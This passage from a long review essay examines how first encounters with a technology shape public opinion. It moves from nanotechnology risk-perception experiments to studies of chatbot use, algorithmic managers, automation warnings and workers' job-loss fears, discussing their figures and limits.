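Nanotechnology arrived much more quietly. ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* reported that early products included golf clubs, tennis rackets and antimicrobial food containers. Most people had barely heard of the field, but polls found that those who had heard of it mostly liked it. These findings led to the "familiarity hypothesis" that support would grow as awareness did, as described in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

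The study's working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), reports a survey of 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology, and about 350 also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then said whether they thought the benefits or the risks were greater.

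Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the unfamiliar. This gap isn't clear support for the familiarity hypothesis, because the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Kahan and colleagues attributed the gap largely to selection, concluding that certain people, especially those with individualistic values, were inclined both to learn about new technology and to approve of it.

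The extra paragraphs left the average rating almost unchanged, at 2.65 instead of 2.66 on a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more benefit relative to risk. But the average among "hierarchical individualists", who value established authority and private initiative, rose from 2.65 to 2.81, while the average among "egalitarian communitarians", who value equality and collective interests, fell from 2.73 to 2.57. The egalitarian communitarians' average went from 0.08 points above the other group's to 0.24 points below it.

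These shifts are modest and come from small subgroups of the 350 people who read the paragraphs. Reading two paragraphs also gives people very little familiarity with a technology, so the experiment doesn't show what months of using a product would do. It is still a good reason not to expect information alone to reassure everyone, and to distrust simple comparisons of AI users with non-users.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a follow-up experiment that comes closer to the question of first forms. In it, 1,600 Americans, 85% of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, each read one of four versions of a made-up newspaper story. All four contained the same balanced information and differed only in the headline and the first and last paragraphs, which stressed a different use of nanotechnology in each version.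 The table gives the average perceived risk relative to benefit on a six-point scale, where higher means riskier.

| Use stressed in the story | Everyone | Egalitarian communitarians | White male hierarchical individualists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer goods | 3.06 | 3.03 | 2.74 |
| Helping government monitor pollution | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Commercial environmental clean-up | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.89 |
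| Detecting chemical and biological weapons | 3.26 | 3.36 | 2.99 |

For many participants, the story must have been close to a first encounter with nanotechnology, and the use it stressed affected their view of the technology in general, though the largest overall difference was only 0.2 points. Oddly, the technology seemed riskiest when the story stressed protection against weapons, perhaps because fear of an attack carried over to it. The effect also depended on the reader. Among the white male hierarchical individualists, 49% agreed that the risks were likely to be large after the consumer story and 62% after the pollution story, but with fewer than 80 men in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

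Outside experiments, people form their own associations. In 2011 Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Elizabeth Corley examined which areas Americans connected with nanotechnology, such as medicine, the military or consumer products, and how those connections changed the way perceived risks and benefits influenced their overall attitude. But a survey of current associations can't show which one came first, and people who already like a technology may be quicker to think of its medical uses. Kahan and Rejeski's experiment can't isolate the effect of coming first either. The use that participants read about was the first for many of them, but it was also the most vivid and the most recent, and they gave their opinions straight afterwards.

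### Why AI may behave differently

Most people have never operated a reactor or knowingly chosen a nanomaterial, so their opinions of these technologies rest on news, argument and imagery. Chatbot users, however, get direct experience every day. On the averaging model, that experience should weaken first impressions of AI much faster than early impressions of nuclear power.

AI products also change much faster than nuclear plants. Slovic and colleagues assumed a working life of 40 years for existing plants, so someone's impression of their local plant in 1975 could still have been roughly accurate in 2005. An early opinion of AI goes out of date much sooner, which matters most for people who stopped using it after a bad early experience.

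AI products change quickly, which makes the first form people meet harder to define. ChatGPT in 2022 produced text and often got things wrong, while today's version is far more capable and also makes images and carries out tasks. A survey would record people who started with either version as having met a chatbot first, although their experiences may have less in common than those of two people who first encountered a GM soybean decades apart.

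AI most resembles nuclear power in the worry it raises about catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that when a disaster is unlikely but very severe, a single bad event can demonstrate the danger, while it takes a very long time without one to demonstrate safety. A year of helpful answers from a chatbot is little evidence about whether people could keep control of far more powerful systems. Everyday use could therefore change people's views of privacy or work while leaving an old picture of AI catastrophe, perhaps from a film, mostly unchanged.

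## Experiments that gave people a chatbot

The history of nuclear power suggests that everyday use of AI might not change how people imagine an AI catastrophe. If so, giving people a chatbot should change what they think of chatbots and little else. Two teams tested this in randomized experiments in 2023, when most people had never tried a chatbot, and a third team had students talk to one every evening for five days in 2025. All three measured opinions very soon after use, so they can't show whether an effect lasts for years.

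### A first conversation in April 2023

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) came closest to studying a true first encounter. The researchers ran the experiment in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, with 220 participants. Some talked briefly with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and the rest did not. The researchers asked how frightening, enjoyable and human the chatbot seemed. To test whether the conversation also affected views of other uses of AI, they asked about AI in medicine, recruitment and government.

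The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more inclined to enjoy it. It also gave them a more critical and realistic idea of what the chatbot could do. Participants became less afraid of medical AI too, but their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not fall, and they became no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

This result fits poorly with the simplest form of the affect heuristic, in which people judge all AI by one general feeling. A pleasant chat should then have made every use of AI seem safer. Perhaps the feeling affects only how people judge uses they can picture. Someone who has just watched a program answer questions can easily imagine it answering a patient's questions, but learns little from the chat about what it would be like for AI to help run a country.

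Using a chatbot in April 2023 would have been a new experience for most people, at least in Britain. YouGov asked 34,211 people there between 14 April and 4 May whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and 82% had not, according to Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*. Far more people had heard of such tools. In the samples described in *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, self-reported awareness of them rose from 30% in January 2023 to 73% in April. Many of Schmidt's participants had therefore probably formed an impression of chatbots from the news before they typed anything. Many must also have used a voice assistant or a face filter, so the experiment is about people's first chatbot, which for most of them wasn't their first AI.

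*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* compared people's views of medical AI in 2022 with their views in 2024. Opinion became more negative overall, and the share of people who saw mainly risks more than doubled. The decline was smaller among people who had been exposed to ChatGPT. Exposure was associated with a more positive view mainly among people who had been unsure in 2022. Those who already had an opinion changed their views about as much whether or not they had been exposed.

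That study didn't randomly assign people to use ChatGPT, so those who were warming to AI may have been the ones who tried it. Still, the effect was in the same direction as the one Schmidt and colleagues found. The result also suggests that an encounter with a chatbot matters most to people who don't yet have an opinion, and that two years of other influences can easily outweigh it.

### Three work tasks with ChatGPT

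Haslberger and colleagues ran a much larger experiment between 19 and 28 July 2023. YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, which they needed because the researchers couldn't build ChatGPT into the survey. Two-thirds were men and almost four in five had a degree. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and told the other 537 not to use it.

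Participants first improved a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work. They then judged which of two texts, one for and one against a universal basic income, was more persuasive. Finally, they answered three questions about a difficult passage from a practice test for American law schools. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus worth half their normal payment. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy. The session typically took about 28 minutes.

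The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI, but it made them more positive. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with each statement. The last column gives the range of true differences that fits the data, calculated from the standard errors that Haslberger and colleagues report.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points | 95% interval |
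| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| Government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 | −14.2 to −2.4 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 | +3.1 to +14.5 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 | +1.4 to +13.6 |
| AI or other software will replace my job (likely within five years) | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 | −7.4 to +2.0 |
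| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill (likely within five years) | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 | −3.3 to +3.7 |

The most important result here is the fall in the number of people who called AI a serious threat to humanity, because it shows that using a chatbot can affect answers about catastrophe as well as about chatbots. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the researchers having asked about ten things. But "a serious threat to humanity" is vague, and some participants may have taken it to mean extinction, while others may have thought of mass unemployment or a flood of fake news.

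The effect on support for regulation is less certain, and 58% of those who had used ChatGPT still wanted limits on some forms of AI. The statement also covered only limits on use. A person could easily come to want fewer limits while still wanting as many safety tests before release.

In the published version of the study, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) concluded that using ChatGPT strengthened support for policies that help people into work, so participants did not become less keen on government action in general. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the same study, mentions job guarantees and retraining programmes. The researchers suggested that people who expected to gain from AI themselves could still see that others might lose, and wanted the government to help them. This is possible, but one of the tasks was about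 a universal basic income, and some people who asked ChatGPT to compare the two texts may have been reacting to what it wrote about social policy.

Average expectations of job loss were about the same with and without ChatGPT, but some subgroups differed. Among women, the share who thought they would probably lose their job for lack of technological skill was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Among men it was 8% and 10%, and among people without a degree it was 6% and 14%. Only about 210 people had no degree, and the researchers compared many subgroups, so one or two large differences could have arisen by chance. Still, it is plausible that watching ChatGPT rewrite an email could reassure some people and unsettle others.

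The impressionable-years hypothesis suggests that effects should be larger in young people. Haslberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT's effect on views of AI did not differ significantly between people aged 45 or under and older people. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the younger group included people as old as 45, and an effect of the same size on the day of the experiment could still last longer in younger people.

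### How much to make of a ten-point fall

For most participants, the experiment was an early encounter with a chatbot, though not the first. Only 30% said they used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account. When the researchers left out the frequent users, the share who called AI a serious threat still fell from 51% to 41%, and support for limits fell by 8 points.

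That result counts against the strongest version of the first-form hypothesis, that people's first encounter with AI fixes their views of it. Everyone with an account had told YouGov in the spring that they had used ChatGPT before, so even the lapsed users had already encountered it, yet three more tasks easily shifted their views. Since those views changed so easily, it is doubtful that the new ones lasted any longer than the old ones.

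The ten-point gap may also overstate the effect of using ChatGPT. People who had just used it for half an hour at the researchers' encouragement may have felt that a favourable answer was expected, or been grateful for the help. The comparison group did the same tasks but was told not to use ChatGPT, which could have made it seem slightly illicit. Part of the gap would then come from that group becoming more wary. The researchers had tried a group whose instructions didn't mention AI, but they dropped it because its answers were worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway.

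There are two good explanations for the drop in worry. One is the affect heuristic, which fits the pattern in the table and is consistent with the vast majority of the ChatGPT group rating it useful. The other is that people may have noticed what ChatGPT couldn't do and concluded that something so limited was no threat to humanity.

The participants' written answers give the second explanation a little support. At the end of the survey, the researchers asked what mattered most in dealing with the effects of AI on the labour market. They removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group encouraged to use it, and then used a statistical program to sort the rest by theme. That group wrote slightly more about the limitations of AI (about 1.4 percentage points of the average answer) and slightly less about job losses (about 1.3 points). The tone of the two groups'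 answers was practically the same.

Both explanations predict that people will worry less after using a helpful but limited chatbot, so the experiment can't separate them. Separating them would require a chatbot that is both helpful and alarmingly capable, and nobody in the experiment had one. In the spring, YouGov found 5,350 people with their own accounts, and 84% of them had free ones. Free accounts ran on GPT-3.5 that summer, while the stronger GPT-4 was for subscribers, so most participants probably used GPT-3.5.

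### Why the two 2023 experiments disagree

Schmidt and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's views of AI's more abstract uses. Three months later, Haslberger and colleagues found that working with a chatbot made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. The two findings appear to conflict over whether the effects of using a chatbot extend beyond people's views of familiar uses of AI.

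Some of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Schmidt and colleagues asked about fear of AI in areas such as recruitment and government, which a person could have without thinking that humanity is in danger, since even a simple recruiting program can treat applicants unfairly. The most similar measures in the two experiments are hope for AI's benefits to society, which didn't change in the smaller one, and the belief that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, which rose by 7.5 points in the larger one.

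Even there, the size of the experiments could account for much of the difference. Suppose that Schmidt and colleagues had divided their 220 participants equally and asked them whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity, and that the conversation really did lower agreement from 49% to 39%. An experiment of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, or about half the time if it used a detailed rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. The experiment by Haslberger and colleagues had about a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. So the smaller experiment could well have missed a real effect on abstract questions, and its null results are weak evidence that there was none.

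The activities were also very different. People who chat with a chatbot for a few minutes see that it is polite and fluent, while people who use one to edit an email and work through a law-school passage, with money at stake, see that it can be useful. Usefulness seems more relevant than politeness to whether AI does more good than harm. The ChatGPT tasks also took longer.

Prior experience is a less convincing explanation. Haslberger and colleagues thought complete novices would be more impressed than their account holders, so their results were probably conservative. If so, Schmidt's participants should have changed their minds more than theirs did. However, people who open an account in the first months of a new technology may be unusually ready to think well of it, and a good experience may change their views more than it would for someone who had stayed away.

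The dates of the experiments may also matter. On 30 May 2023, between the two, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July, participants could have read in a newspaper that "AI poses a serious threat to humanity". Mutz's work on unemployment suggests that people connect private experience to public questions when news coverage links the two. The ChatGPT group may have weighed half an hour with a helpful program against a warning they had heard recently, whereas in April fewer people would have had such a warning in mind. Neither experiment can test whether the timing had this effect.

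The larger experiment deserves more weight on catastrophe because it included a direct question about a threat to humanity and had enough participants to detect a moderate effect. The smaller one is better evidence about novices. Together, they make it fairly likely that a good session with a chatbot temporarily lowers worry about AI somewhat, and more so for uses similar to the session. This effect is much smaller than the 25-point gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey, though the questions and countries differ.

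### Five days of friendly conversation

People may need more than half an hour to get used to a chatbot before their views of AI change. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes an experiment in Singapore that tested longer use. Between March and June 2025, students at a local university talked to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes an evening, from Monday to Friday. On the first day they pasted in a standard instruction that made it respond like a friend, and they could talk about anything.

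Every student also spent another week writing a journal, with a weekend between the two weeks. Twenty-seven students, chosen at random, began with ChatGPT, and the other 25 began with the journal. Of the 86 who had signed up, 34 missed the briefing, broke the rules or withdrew, which left 52. These students answered the same survey at the end of each week.

After the week with ChatGPT, students rated the empathy of the technology at 67.8 out of 100, compared with 51.6 after the week of journaling. This large difference is partly to be expected, because questionnaire items such as "The system understood my intentions" suit a chatbot better than the Word document students used for journaling. Students also rated AI as slightly more alive after talking to it, at 3.28 instead of 3.00 on a five-point scale, but not significantly more human.

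Participants' overall attitude to AI was about the same after using ChatGPT as after journaling, averaging 3.37 and 3.40 on a five-point scale. Their trust in AI, sense of its safety and dependence on it were also about the same. Self-esteem was slightly lower after the ChatGPT week, but the Singapore researchers compared about twenty outcomes, enough to produce about one significant difference by chance.

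Students changed their view of the chatbot and not their view of AI, which seems to support Schmidt and colleagues. But the experiment would struggle to detect a lasting effect, which is the kind that matters here. Suppose a week of friendly chat permanently raised a student's attitude toward AI by 0.2 points. The 25 students who wrote journals first would score 0.2 higher in the second survey than in the first. The 27 who talked to ChatGPT first would keep their extra 0.2 points through the journaling week, so their two scores would be the same. The average difference across all 52 students would be only about 0.1, just inside the reported interval of −0.15 to 0.10.

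The researchers didn't survey students before the first week, so they couldn't tell whether attitudes changed from where they began. The students were also poor stand-ins for people new to AI. By 2025 most undergraduates had probably used ChatGPT for coursework, so a friendly version was only partly new to them. The survey also had no questions about catastrophe or regulation. Still, the experiment shows that people can come to feel understood by a chatbot without thinking better of AI in general, so the warmth of a companion app may not affect its users' political views about AI.

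### Did weak early chatbots leave people underrating AI?

Many people first tried a chatbot in late 2022 or 2023, when chatbots could write a passable poem but made up sources and failed at simple arithmetic. A common claim is that these people decided AI was overrated and still think so. If that is true, the version they used first would matter more than whether it was a chatbot or some other form of AI.

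The experiments support the first part of this story. Schmidt's participants became more critical of the chatbot's abilities after talking to it, and Haslberger's wrote a little more about limitations after using it. One of the British participants described such programs as "regurgitating information that they have scavenged" and thought they were of extremely limited use. But Schmidt and colleagues called the new view realistic, and in April 2023 it was, because GPT-3.5 made a great many mistakes. People who noticed those mistakes would be underrating AI today only if they had not changed their minds as the models improved.

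Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, 23% of the account holders in Haslberger's survey had tried it and stopped using it. The survey doesn't show why. Some may have had no use for it, while others may have been disappointed and stayed away, as in the hot stove effect.

People's opinions of AI can fall out of date even if they keep using it. Suppose that AI improves at a steady rate and that people judge it by the average of everything they have seen it do. Someone who has used chatbots regularly for the four years since ChatGPT came out would now picture AI as it was two years ago. Someone who used them only for the first six months would picture AI as it was three months after the release, and so be almost four years behind. Most regular users probably give more weight to what they saw recently, so they should be less than two years behind.

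Free versions create another lag. In the summer of 2023, people who didn't pay used GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had been on sale since March. When the Singapore students were talking to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, OpenAI was already selling subscribers stronger models that reasoned at length before answering. Someone who has used only the free product may judge it accurately and still underrate the best AI available at the time.

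People's impressions of AI also depend on what they ask it to do. The Singapore students rated the intelligence of AI at 3.70 out of 5 both after a week of talking to it and after a week of journaling. GPT-4o was much more capable than the chatbots of 2022, but a friendly conversation about one's day reveals little of that difference. Someone who only asks today's best model for recipes might notice hardly any improvement over the models of 2023.

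Evidence that people currently expect too little of AI is thin. *AI conversation partners exceed expectations and elicit less anticipatory anxiety* reports an experiment in which participants said what they expected before two spoken conversations, one with a person and one with an AI, and the AI turned out better than they had expected. But they were judging the AI as company, and people can underestimate how pleasant a chatbot will be without underestimating what AI could do to the job market or a power grid. No study appears to have asked people when they first used a chatbot and then tested how well they know what AI can do now. Without such a study, the claim about outdated impressions is plausible but unproven, and the number of people it describes is unknown.

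It is also unclear whether correcting an outdated impression would make people more worried. The best models are now far stronger than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so they are both more useful and more obviously capable of harm. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary, people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more. Surveys of American workers that ran through the first half of 2026 show signs of this. Those who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, and the fear was concentrated among people who used it for core parts of their work, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. Heavy users may differ from other workers in many ways, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI always reassures people.

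Someone could repeat the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues with a current model and harder tasks, such as building working software. If using the model made participants more likely to call AI a threat to humanity, then participants in 2023 were probably reassured because the models were weak, and people who used chatbots only that year may still feel reassured.

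## Meeting AI as a manager or a competitor at work

The chatbots in those experiments did what people asked. At work, people also meet AI they neither choose nor control, such as software that assigns tasks or does a job more cheaply than a person can. If the form of a first encounter matters, a bad encounter of this kind should affect people's views. The effect might also last, because an employee with an unfair automated manager keeps having bad experiences.

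### An algorithm hands out the work

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested how having an algorithm as a boss affects people's political views. Their experiment appeared in the *British Journal of Political Science*, and King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises it. They ran the experiment in February 2023 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They invited 2,375 American workers, and 1,502 stayed until the last of three surveys.

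The first survey paid workers 80 cents. Among other things, it asked whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a person to make public decisions, such as who gets parole or food stamps and where police patrol. It ended by offering two more tasks, cataloguing short texts for $1 and rating comments by their tone for $3. The rating task supposedly suited people good at seeing the bigger picture. Margalit and Raviv wrote the offers so that workers would clearly prefer the rating task.

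Three days later, the researchers told the workers which task they had been given and whether a computer algorithm or a member of the hiring team, identified by an ordinary first name, had made the decision. Workers given the lower-paid task read that the decision maker thought them less suitable for the better one. The researchers had actually assigned everyone at random, and both tasks were the same work under different names. The experiment therefore tests the effect of believing that an algorithm has judged you.

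The work itself was a second experiment. Each worker read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative they were. Some workers got almost all favourable comments about AI, some got almost all unfavourable ones, and the rest got comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited them to a survey that asked again about algorithms in public policy.

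Workers with an algorithmic manager were less satisfied with their assignment than workers with a human manager, and they put less effort into the task. They also seemed to make more mistakes, although that difference could be due to chance. But their support for AI in public policy hardly changed. Margalit and Raviv estimated the effect in several ways, and the estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on their index of support, too small to distinguish from zero. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given workers the task they wanted.

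The comments had a clearer effect. Several days after reading eight favourable comments about AI, workers scored 0.043 to 0.045 higher on the same index than those who had read about fashion. The largest estimate for the algorithmic manager had a standard error of about 0.007, so the true effect could plausibly be as high as 0.025, a little more than half the effect of the comments.

### Was the algorithmic boss too weak a test?

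Most workers noticed whether a human or an algorithm had given them their task, so inattention probably doesn't explain the missing effect. In the last survey, 73% of those with an algorithmic manager correctly recalled it, while only 10% of those with a human manager thought an algorithm had chosen their task. Of the workers assigned by an algorithm who commented on the decision, 44% mentioned the algorithm. One objected that an algorithm didn't know them personally. Margalit and Raviv also looked separately at the workers who had noticed the algorithm and found no effect. Support hadn't changed immediately after the task either, so there was no early effect that wore off before the last survey.

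Selective dropout isn't a good explanation either. Everyone got the same invitation to the second round, so those who ignored it can't have been reacting to the algorithm. The treatment was also strong enough to have some effect, since satisfaction and effort fell.

The experiment was a very mild version of working for an algorithm. The task was supposed to take about eight minutes, and the workers who lost out missed $2. A driver whose income has depended on an app for two years has been subject to thousands of such decisions, some of which may have cost a day's pay. The experiment is good evidence that one small disappointment doesn't change people's politics, but weak evidence about whether years of these decisions change a driver's.

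The workers may also have been managed by software before. Only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT, which was less than three months old, but they were used to getting jobs from a computer system through Mechanical Turk, even if nobody had called it an algorithm.

The survey questions also limit the result. Supporting a government's use of AI is different from supporting AI regulation. Someone might let an algorithm decide where to put street lights and still want strict rules for the companies that build such systems. None of the questions dealt with catastrophic risk.

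### Why did eight comments do more than a boss?

Favourable comments about AI persuaded workers whether or not they had started out sceptical of AI in government. Compared with workers who had read comments about fashion, those who had read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read unfavourable ones were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI in parole decisions barely changed. Favourable comments about fashion had no such effect, so a positive tone alone doesn't explain the result.

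Mutz's work suggests one explanation. The comments connected AI to political questions for the reader by discussing accuracy or racial bias in automated decisions, while losing a $2 bonus to an algorithm didn't make that connection. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the comments were also much closer to the survey questions than the experience with the manager was. If the survey had asked whether companies should be allowed to use algorithms to assign work, the manager might have had a larger effect.

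This result seems to conflict with the British experiment in which half an hour with ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a threat to humanity. However, participants in that experiment gave their opinions in the same session, and they met ChatGPT as a helper. The questions were also about AI in general, so they were closer to what participants had just experienced.

### Telling people that a machine could take their job

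Very few experiments could ethically replace workers with machines, so researchers have instead told people about the threat, or made them think about it, and then asked what the government should do. These studies show what people want once they have the threat in mind, though they don't measure the effect of experiencing AI directly.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three such experiments, which she circulated in 2019 and published in 2022. Learning about automation gave people a more accurate idea of the threat to American jobs. But the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reported that it neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept opposing immigration and trade even after seeing evidence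 that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

Zhang and Anil Menon later tried to make the threat more urgent by giving some of 2,440 US adults a forecast that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, 2025). Support for the policies in the survey, including limits on automation, barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. That is odd, because many participants will have retired by then. The researchers suggested that people found the distant date more believable.

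An earlier Spanish experiment, reported in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, had a different result. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 people in the workforce in late 2018. They asked a third of the participants a few questions about whether technology would help or harm their own job prospects, without giving them any new information. Other groups got similar questions about trade or the environment, or no questions at all. Everyone then said whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work.

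People who had just thought about technology were somewhat more likely to want it slowed down. The effect came from those whom a statistical model predicted to be pessimists, based on facts such as their age and occupation. Thinking about technology had no clear effect on support for unemployment benefits or social services, even among them. In the group that got no questions, under 5% wanted to slow technology down, while 66% wanted to speed it up.

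These experiments suggest that people who feel threatened by a technology would rather hold it back than be compensated for the damage. If so, Zhang's first experiments may have found nothing partly because their questions were about retraining and trade. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues that fits this reading. Workers watched a video of an AI model doing the core task they performed most often. The video affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The results from the forecasts that Menon and Zhang used are harder to explain this way, because Menon and Zhang did ask about limits on automation. Perhaps people find it more convincing to watch a program do their own job than to read a forecast date.

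How people respond to news about technology and jobs may also depend on how much they already know about technology. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about the effect of technology on either routine or white-collar jobs. The news had only a modest effect on support for regulating AI on average, but a strong effect among people who knew more about technology. They may have found it easier to work out what the news meant for them.

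### How long the effect of a warning lasts

Battiston and colleagues checked whether such effects survive. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and each version promised matching policies. The table shows, in percentage points, how these groups' answers differed from those of people who read no statement.

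| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

The pessimistic statement increased support for action, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition for it or more likely to think they would lose their own jobs. They seem to have been worried about workers in general. Even without a statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

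A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences between the groups. A follow-up of that size would very probably have detected the original effects if they had lasted in full, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of a point or two. Events in between included a US presidential election and the collapse of the German government. Events like these could weaken a first impression of AI too. The comments in Margalit and Raviv's experiment still had an effect after four to seven days, but nobody checked whether it lasted two months.

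### Who fears for their job

Most workers don't expect AI to take their job soon. In Gallup's workforce survey of February 2026, which the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management reported, 18% of American workers thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their current job within five years, up from 15% a year earlier. The magazine gives a margin of error of 0.9 points, which is too small for the sample of 3,717 it reports, but the three-point rise is probably real even if the sample was that small.

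Among people whose employer had adopted AI, 23% thought so. About four in ten workers were in this group, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 15%. Working near AI is therefore associated with more fear, although employers probably adopt it first where it can do more of the work.

The survey also found the hot stove effect, avoidance after a poor experience, among a minority of workers who had AI tools available but didn't use them. About a quarter of these non-users said they had tried AI at work and not found it helpful, while 46% said they preferred to keep working as they did.

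Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%. Workers who used generative AI at work averaged 25%, and the others averaged 18%. Among users, those who spent ten more hours a week with AI gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average, even when the researchers compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad line of work.

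Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job openings in the occupations most exposed to it. They think workers learn what AI can do by using it and draw their own conclusions before any jobs are lost. That is plausible, but the survey didn't follow the same people over time, so workers who already feared for their jobs may have started using AI more to keep up.

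The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* seems to contradict this. In its survey, workers who used AI were much less worried about its effects on their own careers and the whole economy. The conflict may arise partly because expecting to lose a job is different from worrying about it. A programmer might think there is a one-in-four chance that AI will take her job and not worry much, because she expects to find another. Worry may depend on how bad the loss would be, and people who are good with AI probably expect to find new work.

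### Trades that AI entered early

Some people already compete with AI for work. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work were presumably more likely to respond, so the true shares could well be lower. On Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, monthly earnings fell by about 5% in the kinds of work most exposed to it, compared with other kinds.

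These figures describe what happened to people's work, not what they now think of AI. The best record of how opinions changed comes from China. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 digital painters from 2021 to 2025, with a questionnaire and a long interview every year. Eleven were professionals in fields such as game art and commercial illustration, and six painted as a hobby. The first round took place before image generators reached the public, so the study has a record of opinions from before the competition began, which almost all the others lack.

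The painters first resisted AI. Later they began using it, often reluctantly and because other painters did, and by the end they were rethinking what their work was for. Their feelings went from curiosity to anxiety and from excitement to fatigue, before settling into something calmer. But their worries about copyright and the value of creative labour grew as they got used to the tools.

The painters' willingness to use AI changed a great deal while their main objection to it grew stronger, so their first impression neither stayed fixed nor was erased by new experiences. The hot stove effect didn't preserve their early hostility, because avoiding AI would have put their livelihoods at risk. Bird, whose research Meng and colleagues discuss, likewise found that many artists adopt AI to survive in a competitive market, not because they like it. People whose trade AI has entered may therefore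 use it heavily and still firmly oppose it, which would be hard to detect in a survey that compares users with non-users.

The sample of 17 was very small, though, and only 13 people took part in the last two rounds. Three of the four who dropped out were professionals. If any of them left because AI had ruined their trade, the study lost its most relevant participants. All the painters were between 19 and 34 and had already heard of generative AI when they joined. The study also had no comparison group, such as Chinese plumbers of the same age, whose opinions of AI might have changed in a similar way over those years.

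### What these workers want regulated

Artists mostly seem to want rules for their own market. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative professionals and, according to Meng and colleagues, grouped their demands into consent, credit and compensation. Artists wanted a say in whether companies could train AI on their work, and some wanted payment or credit. Others didn't want credit because it might associate them with poor AI images.

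American screenwriters made similar demands when they went on strike in 2023. Their settlement lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require it. Studios must also tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. These rules cover who controls a script and who gets paid for it. A studio could follow all of them while using an AI system that was dangerous in other ways.

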